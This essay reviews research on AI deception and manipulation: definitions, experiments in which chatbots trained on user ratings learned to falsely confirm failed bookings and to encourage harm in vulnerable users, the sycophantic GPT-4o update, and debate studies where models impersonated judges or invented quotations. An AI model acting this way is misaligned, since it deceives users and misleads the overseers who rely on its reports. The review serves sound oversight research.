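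Whether an open threat counts as manipulation depends on whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll and colleagues classify influence that people know about as persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. A chatbot that openly threatens to cancel a discount would be coercive by their definition and manipulative by Kenton and colleagues', though the label matters little as long as someone checks for both.

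Harm is the most difficult of the four because it requires a view about what is good for people. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe. Almost everyone would call that beneficial, but people disagree about a news feed that changes its readers' politics. Carroll and colleagues don't require intent either, since there is no consensus on how to measure it.

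### Whose belief has to be wrong?

*AI Deception* (2025), a large survey led by researchers at Peking University, adopts the functional approach and cites the 2021 paper. Its definition requires the receiver's belief to differ from the signaller's, though the belief need not be false. The receiver's action must be a rational response to that belief and must bring the signaller an actual or potential gain.

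The last condition is a big change, because Kenton and colleagues compare the message with the world. Suppose the chatbot relies on an out-of-date stock database that shows two pairs of headphones, but a delivery has just brought in 200. "Only two left" is false and earns a sale, so it is deception under the 2021 definition. It isn't deception under the survey's definition, because the customer and the chatbot have the same information. If the database shows 200 pairs but thieves have taken all except two, the chatbot's claim is true by luck, and it is deceptive only under the survey's definition.

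The survey's classifications are closer to what most people mean by deception. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly says that a deceiver must privately maintain an accurate view of the facts while misleading someone else. But the survey also says it will avoid mental-state analogues, and belief is a mental state, just as intention is.

The causal approach avoids this problem because it defines belief by behaviour too. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the statement to be false. A chatbot that writes "only two left" and then accepts an order for fifty pairs is acting as though at least fifty are in stock. Read this way, the survey's definition requires no access to a hidden mind, but it does require experiments on the system, which the original definition mostly avoided.

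The survey also handles accidental falsehoods well. It treats a falsehood as strategic if it becomes more likely when it benefits the sender more, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver believes and does. A chatbot that learned to falsely claim shortages whenever customers hesitated would probably meet these criteria, while a falsehood that happened to succeed once during training would not.

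### Attempts that don't work

The 2021 definitions of deception and manipulation both require the human to respond. If a customer doesn't believe a chatbot's lie and leaves, the chatbot hasn't deceived them, even if it planned the lie carefully.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Laura Weidinger, another of the 2021 authors, is a senior author. The researchers ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

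For the public policy conversations, a second language model checked each response for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency or scarcity (such as "only two left"). Cues appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model being tested had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. The 8.8% figure is more worrying, because the model used those cues without being told to.

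Using more cues didn't reliably make the model more successful. On public policy, both versions of the model did better than the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them and getting people to agree to sign a petition, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. In finance, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening beliefs but not at reversing them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and attacks on other groups with more. These last results are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

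Under the 2021 definition, 30.3% is not a rate of manipulation, because many of those responses may have had no effect. The number of people who changed their minds isn't one either, since the same conversations also contained ordinary arguments. To apply the definition, we would have to know that a particular person acted because of a manipulative cue, and we can't learn that from an experiment that compares averages. It is also unclear what the model gained, because its goal came from a prompt, while Kenton and colleagues define benefit by the training objective or by an objective inferred from the model's behaviour.

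Akbulut and colleagues measure attempts at manipulation separately from their effects. They regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because it shows no respect for a person's ability to reason. Failed attempts also matter for a practical reason. If a chatbot lies to a hundred customers and three believe it, only three of the lies count as deception under the 2021 definition, but a developer should worry about all hundred, since the next customers may be more trusting.

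Counting attempts raises the question of intent again, because an attempt is normally intentional. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberate, but they count cues in the text regardless of what produced them. Developers can count these cues before they release a model, when they can't yet count the responses of its future users.

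## Whether human feedback and debate prevent deception and manipulation

Human feedback can make manipulative messages rarer, but Kenton and colleagues pointed out that this works only if the raters aren't manipulated too. They suggested that someone other than the system's conversation partner could do the rating.

### How feedback tampering works

An agent can tamper with its feedback without planning to. Suppose a developer trains a travel chatbot on customers' ratings, and the chatbot fails to book a flight because of a software error that the customer can't see.

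1. The chatbot's replies vary by chance. Most admit the failure, but a few say that the flight is booked.
2. Customers don't like hearing about errors, so only 30% of them give an honest reply a thumbs-up. A false confirmation gets one from 90%.
3. Training therefore makes false confirmations more common.
4. The next round of training starts with more false confirmations, and the process repeats.

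The ratings in this case accurately record what customers thought, so even a perfect reward model would reward the lie. The problem is different with the summaries, which a reward model scored too highly.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this directly. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that other language models simulated. There were four settings:

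- **Booking:** the chatbot tries to book something for the user, but the booking tool returns an error.
- **Therapy-style talk:** the user wants to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and likes being encouraged.
- **Advice:** the user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- **Politics:** the user asks a question that reveals a political opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the chatbot learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The false confirmations are deception under the 2021 definition because they led users to give ratings that increased the chatbot's reward.

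Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give them such encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original, so a developer who relied on average scores would have missed the problem.

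### Does a separate evaluator help?

Williams and colleagues also tried something close to the 2021 paper's suggestion of a separate evaluator. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, however users had rated them. This often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the evaluator to detect.

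Mixing in standard safety examples worked less well. Even when they made up to 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which made it look safer than it was.

Separate human evaluators are worth having mainly because they make it harder for a chatbot to target vulnerable users. The chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it later, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person's weaknesses. But it can still learn tricks that work on most people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on real people's ratings taught models to mislead those people about factual and coding questions.

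The main weakness of the 2024 experiment is that its users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The experiment shows that a model will learn in training to find and exploit users like these if they exist. It doesn't show how many real users are like them, or whether a real chatbot could identify them as easily. The simulation matters less for the booking result, because most people would be pleased to hear that their flight was booked.

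### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT in 2025. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update and said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, *expanding on sycophancy*, it said the chatbot had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal.

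Some testers felt before the release that the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but OpenAI released it after a trial with a small number of users went well. Like the training, the trial relied partly on users' ratings, so if users like flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both.

This case supports the 2021 warning but isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with lies that users soon discover, such as a false booking confirmation, but it may not help with flattery that people continue to enjoy. Rewarding a system for effects that appear months later also creates an incentive to influence people slowly.

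### How debate is supposed to work

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, could help the evaluator without replacing them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system for winning, so if one falsely claims that a flight is booked, the other gains by pointing to the error message from the failed booking.

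The hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy for both debaters, so that neither could do better by lying. This assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton and colleagues, including Irving, weren't sure that it is, because a simple lie can be more convincing than a complicated truth. They also thought debaters might need to look up information and cite evidence, since a judge who can't see the error message has to rely on the debaters' conflicting claims about it.

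There is also a mathematical argument for debate. Suppose the judge can do only polynomial-time calculations, which roughly means ones that don't become hopelessly slow as problems get bigger. A single system trained on this judge's feedback can solve problems in the class NP. These may be hard to solve, but a correct solution is easy to check, as with a sudoku.

Debate can answer questions in a class called PSPACE, which includes all of NP and many problems whose solutions are hard to check. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. No judge could examine every possible game. But one debater can claim a forced win and name the first move, the other can choose the best reply, and they can continue until the game ends. The judge only has to see who won. If both debaters play perfectly, the one who claimed a forced win will win the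 game exactly when the claim is true.

In practice, debaters are imperfect and judges make mistakes. Kenton and colleagues also warned that if debate can produce more complex behaviour than ordinary reinforcement learning, it might produce agents that are better at deception. They still favoured debate because they hoped that the arguments people find convincing would usually be true.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

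Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to test the assumption in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They argued that defending a false statement isn't a lie if the speaker believes it, so they first asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contentious questions. They kept 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same after rewording. The models then debated each other, sometimes for their own view and sometimes against it, and a weaker model judged.

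All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, but this supports the assumption only weakly. On a typical question, about 85% of the judge's verdicts favoured the same side, whoever argued for it. If the judge and the debaters started with similar views, debaters would win more often with their own views even if lying were easy. Another model, which compared individual arguments, found those against the debater's own view clearer and more relevant.

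Before some debates in the experiment, the researchers let a model choose its side and described a judge who would disagree with the model's view. The models often switched to the judge's side. This is a concern because a debater that picks its position to please the judge doesn't help the judge much.

### When debate helps the judge

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers and measure how often the judge gets them right. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they compare debate with different alternatives. The usual alternative is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Researchers often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat.

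*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) followed up Kenton's earlier suggestion with nine sets of questions, using language models as both debaters and judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Compared with letting judges answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, because they could quote it and give the judge new information. Debate brought little or no benefit on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where everyone had the same information.

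In another test, the AI chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how developers would use these methods. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. Debate made them much better at noticing wrong answers, though slightly worse at accepting right ones. That is probably a good tradeoff for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat it.

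Debate can fail even when lies are easy to refute, because the judge must also be able to recognise a good refutation. In 11 of 12 mistaken verdicts examined on logic problems, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a fairer form of consultancy, in which the AI defended an answer it had produced. In their version of debate, a critic then agreed or disagreed with that answer. They tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. On a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, debate improved three pairs' scores by 7 to 16 points and made no difference to the other two.

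In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true of the other two pairs. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in at most 31% with one, when it mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation fits the 2024 results well, since a critic can add little if it has no useful information that the judge lacks. The critic's first statement also provided nearly all of the benefit, so long debates may be unnecessary just to label an answer.

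People may gain more from debate than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people who weren't experts on the topics. Each had to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements. The AI judges in this table started without any beliefs that the researchers had given them:

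| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes are statistically significant for all except Claude Sonnet 4. People who questioned a consultant didn't improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The human result is encouraging but modest. After reading a debate, people still chose the false statement about four times in ten, compared with the five in ten expected from guessing, and only some of the 507 participants were in this comparison. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The larger AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could add less to what they knew and was more likely to confuse them. Gemma-3-4B is a small model and may have been unable to follow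 the arguments. The weakest judge in the 2024 experiments also did worse with debate than on its own when there was no hidden article.

### What happens when models train to win debates

The 2021 worry was about training, and a model that has merely been told to debate may argue quite differently from one that has practised winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The model played two roles, which the researchers called Alice and Bob. Alice solved the problem, Bob criticised the solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct:

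Alice's reward = share of votes for Alice

Bob's reward = 1 − Alice's reward

If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. The rewards did not depend on the correct answers, but the researchers used those answers to measure the effect of training.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. Her solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge, and 60% of the way through training, nearly all of them did. Her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed nearly half the gap in peak accuracy. Staying at the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

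Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. In early trials he won almost every debate by writing very long criticisms that impressed the judge, so the researchers had to limit their length. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge during training unless developers restrict them. The standard instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded him for defeating Alice, and late in training he rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob often invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues report that a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others also improved accuracy, but the critic learned to mislead the judge.

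"Alignment of Language Agents" was right that debate might train systems to deceive and might still be worth using. In the experiment, Alice's answers improved even though Bob's arguments were often dishonest. That dishonesty is acceptable if developers use the debates only to train Alice and then discard Bob's arguments. It was riskier in this experiment because Alice and Bob were the same model, so the training that taught it to solve problems also taught it to bluff. The experiment doesn't show whether the bluffing carries over to ordinary conversations. Mathematics is also a favourable case because every answer is either right or wrong, whereas a judge of medical or political advice would have much less to check the arguments against.

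### Other remedies

Kenton and colleagues also discussed keeping the reward model up to date by collecting new human judgements during training. This helps when the system produces outputs unlike any that people have already rated. Deciding how often to update is difficult because the reward model and the system it trains are both changing. Updating doesn't help if the system has fooled the people giving the judgements. Williams and colleagues collected new ratings in every round of training, and these also rewarded the false bookings.

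Causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what, could help developers spot the problem before they start training. For the travel chatbot, arrows run from its reply to the customer's belief, from the belief to the rating, and from the rating to the reward. The chatbot can therefore increase its reward by changing what the customer believes, whether or not the belief is true. Tom Everitt and others had used such diagrams to develop three ways of removing the incentive to tamper with feedback. Kenton and colleagues thought all three had drawbacks. Some require very difficult calculations, such as what would have happened under different circumstances, and others make it harder for users to correct a mistaken reward.

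The last idea is to build agents that are uncertain about their objective. Such an agent treats a thumbs-up as evidence of what the customer wants, instead of as the goal itself. A thumbs-up for a false booking confirmation would count for very little, because the customer wanted a flight. This addresses the cause of feedback tampering more directly than the other remedies, but the agent needs a good understanding of how people make mistakes. If it assumes that customers always know whether they have a booking, it will learn to send false confirmations, just like the chatbot that only collects ratings.
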